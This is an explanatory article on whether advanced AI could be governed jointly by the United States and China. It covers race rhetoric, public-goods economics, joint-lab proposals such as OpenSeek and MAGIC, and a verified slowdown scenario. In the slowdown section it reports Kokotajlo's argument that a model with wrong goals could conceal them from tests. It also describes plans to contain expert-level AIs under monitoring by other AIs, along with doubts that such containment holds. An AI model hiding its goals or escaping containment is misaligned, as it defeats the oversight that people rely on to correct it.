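# Pax Machina: whether advanced AI could be governed as a shared global good rather than a national race

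## What it would mean to treat advanced AI as a shared global good

"Pax Machina" is a label for the proposal that the world should manage the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) together, with the United States and China cooperating instead of racing. In modest versions, the two governments would warn each other of dangerous incidents and publish what their researchers learn about safety. In the most ambitious version, they would build and own the most advanced systems together. All versions rest on the idea that AI could harm or enrich people in every country, including the many that build none of it, so its development, safety and benefits concern everyone.

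Pax Machina, Latin for something like "machine peace", is a proposal for a settlement in which neither country can use ownership of the best machine to dictate the peace. The name echoes Pax Romana, the roughly two centuries of relative calm inside the Roman Empire that began with Augustus, and Pax Americana, the long absence of war between great powers after 1945 under American predominance. One dominant power kept each of those peaces, largely on its own terms, so a reader could fairly take the name to mean that one country would do the same with AI.

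### The national race

The rival idea is that AI development is a race in which each country speeds up because it fears the other will win. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as an ordinary person across most mental work, or superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for some two decades, disputes the argument for racing to build AGI. According to that argument, the first country with AGI would set it to work on improving itself, each improvement would make the next one quicker, and superintelligence would soon follow. That country would then have a "decisive strategic advantage", which Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes as a durable and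 possibly permanent lead that reshapes the balance of power. If every step held, coming second would be a disaster and pausing for safety tests would help the other side. Graylin thinks that several steps fail, and that China is mostly trying to get good-enough AI into as much of its industry as it can.

American policy has mostly treated AI as a national race, though the emphasis has changed. The Biden administration saw a race that the United States could lead without necessarily winning, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. President Trump's language is more final in his order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order places the country in a "decisive race". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced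 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the country aims to remain the global leader in AI innovation.

AI companies helped sell the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full page in The Washington Post just after Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

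In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson described two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and wrote that neither was regulated in any meaningful sense (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). A treaty between the United States and China would leave OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, competing as hard as before unless the American government also bound its own companies.

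The word "race" has also drawn criticism. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that talk of a race is reshaping how policymakers, industries and the public in both countries understand the relationship. This is plausible but hard to measure, and dropping the word will not remove the fear behind it if that fear is well founded.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so last year's frontier model is usually no longer at the frontier today. Compute means both the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI, and the amount of calculation this equipment does.

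"Superintelligence" now has a second meaning in Washington. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which made "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the government's preferred terms for all AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions alone for the time being. Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. The White House's term is capitalised and written as two words, while the single word keeps its older, much narrower sense. The similarity could cause real misunderstanding in diplomacy, because someone used to the new federal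 vocabulary could read a call to ban superintelligence as a call to ban all AI.

### Which parts of AI are public goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be shut out of using it. A public good is neither. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples. A stable climate is a public good. A satellite network is a "club good" because its owner can refuse access, but one more user takes nothing from the rest. Ocean fish stocks are a "common good" because they are open to all but can be exhausted. An oil reserve is a private good, even when it spans a border.

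People supply too few public goods. Suppose a method for catching dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but any company that paid alone would lose $6 million. Each does best if another pays and publishes the method, so it may never exist. If the method were instead worth $12 million to the largest company, that company would pay for it whatever the others did, and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues, borrowing from the economist Mancur Olson, call actors in this position a "privileged group" and suggest that great powers may be in the same position on AI safety. A government that fears an AI disaster enough will fund some safety work out of self-interest, even without a treaty, though it may fund less than the world needs.

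"AI" is too large a thing to put in one of these boxes. Its parts fall in different ones.

| Part of AI | Does use by one leave less for others? | Can somebody shut others out? | Nearest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from AI catastrophes | No | No | Public |
| Safety research | No | For a while, by keeping it secret | Public once published |
| Warnings of danger | No | Yes, by staying silent | Public once given openly |
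| Model weights | No | Yes, unless the owner publishes them | Club |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Private |

Companies can protect a safety technique for a time, but Blomquist and colleagues observe that such advances end up influencing practice across the field, where open publication has been the custom. Warnings also spread once someone gives them, but a government that finds a security flaw in a rival's power grid has a reason to keep it secret, because it could use the flaw in an attack. Graylin wants each side to tell the other about such flaws before criminals find them.

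Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Copying weights costs almost nothing, so one country can use them without leaving less for others. But the owner can keep them private, as the leading American companies do. Several Chinese companies publish theirs. By Graylin's count, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built more than 180,000 variants of them.

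Compute is far from a public good, because a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's, and the seller can refuse to sell it. This limits what sharing a model's weights can achieve, since a country also needs compute to run the model. For this reason, an article in Lawfare proposes both a joint US-China laboratory and a roughly equal split between the two countries of the compute for running its models.

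### Description and choice

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, is the best-known advocate of applying the idea to AI as a whole. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three kinds of catastrophe that AI could bring: weak actors could cause chaos, strong actors could concentrate power in their own hands, and AI systems could escape control. He argues that societies will flourish alongside advanced AI only if they manage it as a global public good. Bengio also wrote that AGI "should be a global public good" in slides on the European Systemic Risk Board's website.

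Saying that advanced AI should be a shared global good proposes a change, because access to the most capable models can be restricted and the chips that run them can't serve everyone at once. The climate is shared whatever anyone decides, but a set of weights on an American company's servers is shared only if somebody decides to share it, and somebody else may decide the reverse. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, describes American authorities using export controls (government limits on what companies may sell or send abroad) to decide which models go to the general public, which go only to approved users and which go to nobody. Chinese companies have moved both toward and away from sharing, and Graylin reports that ByteDance and Tencent now keep some or all of their models closed.

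The phrase "AI is a global good" combines a fact, that safety from an AI catastrophe would protect everyone if the world achieved it, with a demand that governments share things they could keep. The fact alone doesn't establish that the United States should share its models with China. That conclusion also requires a reason for governments to share what they could keep, which is what the political dispute is about. A country can treat AI as a shared global good in the loose sense that all countries have a say in governing it, while admitting that most of it is not a public good in the economist's sense.

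The framing was applied earlier to AI safety, where it fits better. At a September 2024 meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists treated safety protocols and verification methods as the public good. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compared such exchanges with the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with a meeting of about thirty scientists in Nova Scotia and later influenced several nuclear treaties.

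Even there the fit is imperfect. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research that shows how a model reaches its answers may help people supervise it but may also help them build a stronger one. They consider some work easy to separate, such as testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is much harder to separate from capability work. As a rule of thumb, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle seems sound, but nobody has a reliable way to measure either percentage, and a suspicious official can always dispute them.

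Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if everyone shares a duty, it may end up being no one's responsibility. A few companies and two governments create most of the danger at the frontier, and calling safety a global responsibility could excuse them from dealing with it.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Shared efforts also differ in how individual contributions combine, which determines who has to take part. For example, three countries might put 8, 7 and 1 units of effort into safety.

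If safety depends on the sum of contributions, the world gets 16 units, and each unit counts the same no matter who provides it. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of common standards for assessing AI systems, which become more useful as more countries help to write and apply them. A country that stays out does more harm than just withholding its own share, because developers can move to wherever the rules are lightest.

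If safety depends on the single best contribution, the world gets 8, and the two smaller efforts add nothing. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, would fit this case because one team could find it and everybody could use it. The sensible policy is to concentrate money on the strongest researchers and then make sure the result is shared. A race threatens that sharing, since the winner has reasons to keep the result to itself.

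If safety depends on the weakest participant, and that participant's effort is 1, the world's level of protection is also 1. Raising the leader's effort from 8 to 9 changes nothing, while raising the laggard's from 1 to 2 doubles everyone's protection. Graylin gives the example of someone using AI to design a virus. They would still need a machine to make it, and Graylin says those machines come from either China or America. If every manufacturer made its machines block dangerous sequences, a good design would be of little use to a terrorist, but a single manufacturer that didn't would defeat the safeguard.

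Much of the disagreement about cooperation is over which of these patterns fits the worst dangers. Loss of control over a frontier system looks like a weakest-link problem, but only among the developers able to build one. As long as those developers are companies in two countries, a deal between the two governments could cover them. Cheaper training and freely downloadable weights give more developers that ability, so a bilateral deal covers a smaller share of them.

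### The actors and the five positions

The governments of the United States and China matter most, because almost all frontier developers answer to one or the other. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Chinese ones include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, whose best models trail the American ones by some months. Chinese companies are less of a bloc than Washington tends to assume. Graylin notes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's work before it became famous in January 2025. Both countries also need things that other states supply. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* lists Taiwan for making advanced chips, South Korea for memory, the Netherlands for lithography (printing circuits onto silicon), Japan for specialty chemicals and the Gulf states for energy and capital. Several such suppliers have joined Pax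 Silica, an American-led coalition. Most countries supply none of this and will be affected by whatever the others build.

Five positions on what to do recur in the debate:

- Build it jointly: the United States and China, perhaps with others, would pool money and compute in a common project and share what comes out of it.
- Slow it down under a verified agreement: the two countries would limit how fast or how far AI development goes, with "red lines" and an inspectorate of the kind that *A CERN for AI is a distraction* prefers to any joint laboratory.
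- Keep an American or allied lead: the United States and its partners would stay ahead, deny China the most advanced chips and set the rules from a position of strength.
- Cooperate only on shared dangers: the rivals would go on competing but would set up emergency lines and share alignment research, as the Center for American Progress proposes.
- Govern it through the United Nations and new global bodies: all countries would have a voice in the rules, and poorer ones would get help from AI development funds of the sort that *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends.

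People combine these ideas. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes his call with some scorn.

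## The case for building advanced AI jointly

Supporters of a joint enterprise think the United States and China would each gain more from sharing the most advanced AI than from trying to own it first. If both could count on getting it at the same time, neither would have to fear coming second, and their developers would have less reason to skimp on safety. Proposals range from a shared research centre to a treaty that would outlaw every advanced AI project except one.

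### Graylin's "Beyond Rivalry"

Graylin set out his framework in "Beyond Rivalry", an essay in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), and has since developed it in articles and interviews. He objects to the race mostly on practical grounds, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that leads don't last. Even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He estimates that the American lead in frontier models has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3, even while Washington was tightening its export controls. If that is right, the United States would give up little by sharing.

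Graylin uses the stag hunt, a model from game theory, to explain what the two countries should do instead. Two hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds both for a month. A hunter working alone can catch a hare, which lasts a week, but gets nothing if he goes after the stag. Hunting the stag together is best for both, yet hunting hares separately is also stable, because neither hunter gains by being the only one to switch. In Graylin's telling, superintelligence is the stag, and America is chasing it alone while China catches hares by putting good-enough AI into factories and hospitals. He wants both countries to concentrate on hares for now and pursue superintelligence together later, when they know more about its dangers.

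The stag hunt model fits only if neither country can build advanced AI alone, but the American companies pursuing it evidently think they can. Graylin concedes that the military side of the contest looks more like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is always tempted to betray the other. He expects more communication to help in both games.

His institutions go well beyond a laboratory. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, lists:

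- a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for joint research on safety and innovation;
- a Global Data Pool, so that frontier models learn from the whole world's data;
- an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, to regulate advanced AI once it exists;
- a "Guardian AI", a model that would protect people from bad actors and from themselves;
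- a basic income, with housing, healthcare, education and internet access on top;
- retraining for displaced workers, on the pattern of the GI Bill that paid for American veterans' education after the Second World War;
- a Marshall Plan to pay for the transition in developing countries.

These would start in stages. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that working together on safety is a "no-brainer", beginning with hotlines that both governments answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other. He would also narrow American export controls to military and mass-casualty threats. The regulator would be set up when advanced AI arrives, and the joint pursuit of superintelligence would come later. In September 2026 the two governments promised each other an emergency line, but so far they have not promised any of the larger institutions.

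One weakness is that the regulator would start work only once advanced AI exists. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) warn in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a system may improve quickly during training, so checks on the finished model could come too late.

Graylin argues for the laboratory because he sees separate efforts as wasteful. By his count, about a hundred labs around the world are building nearly the same thing, with results a few percent apart. Together they have pushed up the price of chips, memory and energy, and a gigawatt of data centres that cost $10 billion to $12 billion two or three years ago now costs $45 billion to $50 billion. He thinks existing data centres could train one very capable model if everyone pooled them. Companies would then build their own products on it, for business, medicine or other uses.

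Pooling would save the cost of training many similar models, but it would not reduce the compute needed to answer users' questions, which grows with use however many models there are. By Graylin's own account, DeepSeek was a lab of about a hundred people that found cheaper methods because it couldn't buy the best chips. This also counts against a single project, since a committee dividing up the world's compute might well have given the lab none.

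Joint development would benefit the United States and China in different ways. American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, by Graylin's figure, and could spend much less. Chinese developers would get easier access to chips and a share in any superintelligence. Both countries would also gain customers, since Graylin expects two to three billion people, mostly in poorer countries, to come online or move to AI-capable devices within a decade. He calls this enlightened self-interest, which it plainly is for China, but it is for the United States only if the American lead is worth as little as he thinks.

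He also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent. He says it worked because scientists agreed on the threat, substitutes existed and governments could check compliance. But chemical companies kept competing to sell the substitutes, so the treaty is a better model for limiting AI jointly than for building it in a joint laboratory.

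### One lab for two countries

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the most direct proposal for shared ownership. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue for the joint lab by ruling out two simpler ways to end the race.

One alternative to a race is disarmament. When rival countries cut their missile arsenals, both gain because they can spend the savings on schools and hospitals. But a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the cures, inventions and wealth it expects from the same systems, so Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament a nonstarter. Their argument is weaker against a temporary slowdown, which would only postpone those benefits.

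The other is a promise to share model weights. If the leader handed over its weights, a country that had fallen behind could catch up at once, and there would be no race to win. But either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one, and the other would have no good way to tell.

Under this proposal, the American and Chinese governments would set up the best AI lab in the world and give both countries whatever it makes. The lab could be formed by merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investment into it and help it with regulation, until it had the most compute in the world. It would offer researchers the highest pay and the strongest colleagues. As long as the lab stayed at the frontier, each country would know that it was at the frontier too.

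The lab would train one base model, a general system not yet adapted to particular uses. It would then fine-tune, or further train, two versions to suit the politics and values of each country. Separate versions would help because China's internet regulator reviews models before release, and Graylin says it checks their political messaging as well as their safety. An American version would be very unlikely to pass that review, and Americans would not want a model that met its political requirements.

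The roughly equal split of compute would apply to "inference compute", which is used to run a finished model rather than train it. Without the split, if each running copy of the model needed eight chips, a country with 8 million chips could run a million copies, while a country with 800 could run a hundred. The first country would have 10,000 times as many AI programmers, analysts and weapons designers at work, even though both owned the same model. Goldstein and Salib use the same ratio in their argument.

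If both countries had the same model and about the same number of copies, neither could gain a sudden military advantage over the other. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the present balance of power would survive the arrival of very powerful AI, and that the country that was behind would lose its motive for a preventive attack. Their argument depends on both countries having the model at the same time, because even a generous promise to share it later would leave one country vulnerable in the meantime.

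An equal split would, however, change the present balance. The Carnegie Endowment points out that export controls have left Chinese researchers with far less computing power than American ones, so an equal split would end America's lead. It would also need constant renewal. If each country started with 8 million chips and one added another 8 million the following year, that country would have twice as many as the other.

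Equal copies of a model may not give the two countries equal power either. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin, and could perhaps use the same model to produce more goods and weapons. The United States has more allies to use it with. An American president might accept parity in exchange for safety, but would have to defend that concession at home.

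The joint lab would also help a cheater in one way. A secret national project could start from a free copy of the lab's latest model and would need only a modest improvement to pull ahead. Governments would have less money for such a project if they put most of their AI investment into OpenSeek, but somebody would have to check that they did.

Goldstein and Salib expect the joint lab, OpenSeek, to be more careful than rivals in a race. But they don't say that other labs would have to close, and they describe OpenSeek as having global competitors. If Google or Alibaba kept building frontier models, OpenSeek would have to keep beating them, because the arrangement depends on OpenSeek being the best. It would then face the pressure to hurry that it was supposed to remove. Neither government has taken up the proposal.

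### CERN for AI

The idea of an AI laboratory modelled on CERN is older. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed one about nine years ago, according to AXR Lab's *The dark forest of AI cooperation*. Through CERN, Chatham House writes, European countries pooled money and expertise to build particle accelerators and did physics on a scale that none could have managed alone. A similar body for AI safety research would need its own data centres and fast computers.

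Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a larger project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian effort, possibly at several sites, to develop AI securely, safely and in the global interest. Brundage isn't certain that this is the right plan overall, but he thinks it deserves serious consideration.

CERN let the countries of post-war Europe share the cost of the biggest accelerators, which none of them would pay for alone and nobody expected to profit from. Frontier AI no longer has this funding problem, because private companies are paying for it in the hope of enormous profits. The case for pooling therefore has to rest on safety and on sharing the gains, neither of which persuades a company the way a shortage of money would.

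Since then, people have mostly used the name for projects among smaller groups of countries. In *CERN for AI*, Pataki, Reddel and Juijn propose a European Union project, open to like-minded countries outside the EU, with one hub for researchers and up to five for compute. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes that in-house teams work with universities and companies but handle the sensitive research themselves. A board of member representatives would protect the project's mission.

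The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a wider membership of "bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries. It estimates that their pooled compute could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up after that would probably take a lot more investment. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers an American-led partnership between companies and allied governments.

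All of these might be worth building for their members, but each would add another competitor to the race. Graylin's proposal is one of the few that still has America and China share a laboratory. Others have dropped the laboratory. In the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, one reader recalled that people had largely moved from discussing a CERN to discussing an inspection agency.

### MAGIC, a single legal lab

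In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib's project would try to outperform other labs, but this plan would outlaw them through a treaty that the United States and China might lead and every country could join.

A limit on compute would enforce the monopoly. Members would order cloud companies to block any training run above about 10^24 operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip Hausenloy and colleagues use as an example, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in about a month. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell the chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with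 a global cap on compute.

Work at the facility would be deliberately slow. Researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and look for designs with predictable limits. They would move on to stronger models only after proving the current ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The machines would have no connection to the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and work in separate groups, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. Singapore is the suggested site because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

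Members of the consortium would first receive scientific results, such as new medicines, after safety checks. If the consortium eventually built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains. Narrow AI development would continue freely outside the consortium.

The paper acknowledges the proposal's weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, so the compute limit would have to keep falling. Putting all advanced work in one place could slow safety research, which benefits from rival approaches. Wide membership would make the project fairer but less secure. The paper's largest omission is political feasibility, which it does not address.

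Enforcement would be harder today. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that perhaps 30 actors, and fewer than 100, had access to enough compute to train a leading model. Graylin now counts a hundred labs trying to do so, including a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a large model on 50,000 Huawei chips. A cluster of that size, with no American chips, could pass MAGIC's original limit within days.

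Nobody has founded MAGIC, and its supporters have emphasized the ban more than the laboratory. One of the proposal's original authors argues in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* for keeping AI as a tool and not building superintelligence now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, likewise proposes halting dangerous advances while letting people keep the AI they already have. The Trump administration has shown no interest in any central authority. The World Academy of Art and Science quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, as saying in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

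### Spies and soldiers

One objection to a joint lab is that it would give each country's spies easy access. Goldstein and Salib reply that "leaks are a feature" when the people learning from one another come from rival powers that need to advance together. Their reply covers anything the lab intends to share, but not secrets that its American staff might bring from a chip designer or a defence contractor. Both governments would also still want to keep the model from criminals and other countries.

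MAGIC would instead rely on strict secrecy. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from 1942 to 1946. This is a poor example because, although the project was hidden from the public, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its designs to the Soviet Union. MAGIC would also have to recruit from the countries most likely to spy on it, and keeping scientists in separate groups would prevent much of the exchange that makes a shared lab attractive.

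The Carnegie Endowment suggests that if direct technical exchanges prove too risky, America and China could discuss broader approaches to testing. It adds that the next safety breakthrough may well come from China, in which case America would gain from the exchange. This is sensible advice for rivals with separate labs, but staff at a joint lab couldn't limit themselves to discussing general approaches, because they would have to work on the model itself.

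Military use is harder to prevent than espionage, and Goldstein and Salib don't try to prevent it. They expect frontier models to have powerful military uses and want China and the United States to get the models at the same time. That might deter the two from attacking each other, but it is less reassuring for Taiwan, or for any other country that would face a stronger Chinese or American military without a copy of its own.

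Even if the United States and China received the same model at the same time, their militaries could become unequal. Graylin writes that American certification for national security use can take more than 12 months, while Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If so, China could put a shared model into service first. Graylin draws a different conclusion from these delays, that we should care less about who invents the best model.

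Brundage's laboratory would be civilian, and MAGIC would release checked results while keeping its advanced systems on site. Both arrangements make military use less likely than giving governments the weights would. But each government would have less protection if the other cheated, because it would have no copy of its own. A joint lab cannot both arm its members equally and keep its work out of their armies, and the proposals differ on which to choose.

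### If the one lab fails

Putting the most advanced work in one place creates a single point of failure and an obvious target for thieves and saboteurs. A hidden flaw in OpenSeek's base model could end up in both the Chinese and the American versions, because fine-tuning changes only part of what a model has learned.

A good reply is that if an accident in any lab could harm everyone, having many labs is itself dangerous. Suppose ten labs each run an independent 1 percent risk of causing a global disaster. The chance that at least one does is just under 10 percent, so a single lab would be safer even if its risk were several times higher than 1 percent. The figures are invented, but the argument strongly supports MAGIC. It supports OpenSeek much less if other frontier labs keep operating, since the joint lab would then be one more place where an accident could happen.

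The calculation leaves out what labs learn by checking one another's work. One lab may miss a fault that a competitor with a different method would find. MAGIC suggests a compromise, a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs with independent scientific direction, and admits that it would be harder to secure. This seems the best answer to the objection among the designs here. A couple of independent teams, each with the power to stop a training run, would be worth some loss of secrecy.

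### Why would companies join?

Frontier developers would have a lot to lose from joint development. According to Graylin, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026. He thinks the windfall that AI companies expect from reaching AGI first is illusory, but the companies would have to agree with him before they gave up their own models for a shared one.

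He offers them relief from the cost of training and the freedom to sell products built on the common model. That could suit a company that is falling behind, but the leader would be giving competitors its main advantage. Goldstein and Salib would offer talented staff more money and better resources, and they suggest that frontier AI may become so expensive that only governments can pay for it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* proposes dividends for companies that take part in a European project. Private investors have kept paying so far, so these incentives don't look like enough to bring in the strongest developers voluntarily.

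Another obstacle is that the industry helped promote the race, and executives who have spent years warning about a Chinese victory would find it awkward to merge with DeepSeek. Transformer reports that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, appears to have shaped the Biden administration's determination to stay ahead of China.

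Governments could instead order companies to cooperate. Graylin says that in the summer of 2026, days after a nominally voluntary executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline, and that officials later asked OpenAI to limit access to one of its models. Ordering an American company to share its best work and its staff with a Chinese company would be a far larger step and probably end up in court.

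Even with willing companies, someone would have to work out how to start. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticizes people for jumping between designs such as a CERN for AI and a Manhattan Project without much discussion of how to reach them or how to leave them afterwards. The criticism fairly applies to OpenSeek and MAGIC. Graylin does start with small steps such as a hotline, but a hotline can work well for decades without leading to a shared laboratory.

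Cooperation could start smaller, with joint research. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* points out that foundations can fund this research and universities can host it without a treaty, government budget or political sponsor. Researchers from the two countries would at least get used to working together, but companies would keep the frontier models and most of the compute.

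## The case for a verified US-China slowdown

A slowdown would leave OpenAI, DeepSeek and their competitors as separate companies but limit what any of them could build. Its supporters want the United States and China to agree first on the limits, with checks that each side can confirm for itself, and to decide later whether to build superintelligence at all. Sharing a lab might ease the fear of coming second, but it would not solve the problem of controlling what the lab produced, which supporters of a slowdown think will take years.

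In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a capable model with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer had to, so tests could miss the most dangerous failures. He thinks developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps start some training again with a different design. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. If he is wrong and companies can correct each fault as it appears, a slowdown would mostly delay useful technology, but there is good reason not to count on that, because some faults might stay hidden until it is too late.

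Two detailed proposals show what a slowdown could look like. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, would let AI keep improving under a joint limit and move on to superintelligence around 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades.

### Plan A from 2027 to 2040

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It assumes that the American government takes its advice, and it tries to have every other government behave believably. Without a deal, superintelligence in this scenario would arrive in 2030. Kokotajlo says in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* that this is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and that he himself expects superintelligence sooner.

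Little changes at first. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which Kokotajlo says matters but doesn't end the race. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates' options include racing on as before (Plan D), shutting down frontier development (Plan S) and making a deal with China (Plan A). The new president chooses Plan A. Kokotajlo now has some regrets about this order of events, because he thinks China would be more likely to join a system that was already working, so the United States should regulate its own companies first.

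Under the deal, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also locate nearly all existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, according to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario.

AI development resumes under a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable new models may be. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the next stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). From the early 2030s, the United States and China raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. Existing companies keep training and selling models, and people everywhere can use them.

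Somebody has to judge which research would exceed the ceiling. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. The method would be worth a fortune, but it could also let a model pick up dangerous abilities after regulators had tested it. Chinese regulators approve of the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

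The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes this episode and objects that the agreement contains no other way to settle a dispute. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would gladly adopt a better design. The gap is serious because the two presidents would have to renegotiate the ceiling after every important discovery, so its stability would depend on their relationship.

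In the mid-2030s, both countries pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Safety at this stage depends mainly on containing the models rather than on trusting them. Alexander accepts that containment would fail against superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before AI reaches that level. It might also fail with AI at the level of human experts. A reader responding to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that nobody could keep control of a million geniuses, however closely regulators watched them.

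Around 2040, once researchers are very sure the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Elected and party leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse if a leader orders a launch for no reason. The AIs begin building superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says they start this soon only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them.

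In the scenario, the economy does not slow down in the meantime. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans work, and a public dividend replaces lost wages. Countries could use expert-level AI for years before anyone built something stronger, so Plan A avoids much of the loss that led Goldstein and Salib to reject AI disarmament.

### What each country would trade

The United States would give up much of its lead. American companies would have to publish the methods that set their models apart, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that this would cut their profits dramatically. Washington would also have to let Chinese auditors into American data centres. In return, it would know that China was not rushing to superintelligence in its own large data centres. Kokotajlo thinks Americans would also gain protection at home, since a president or company with sole control of superintelligence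 could end their democracy. Nuclear weapons never posed that danger, because a president can't use them to win a domestic political struggle.

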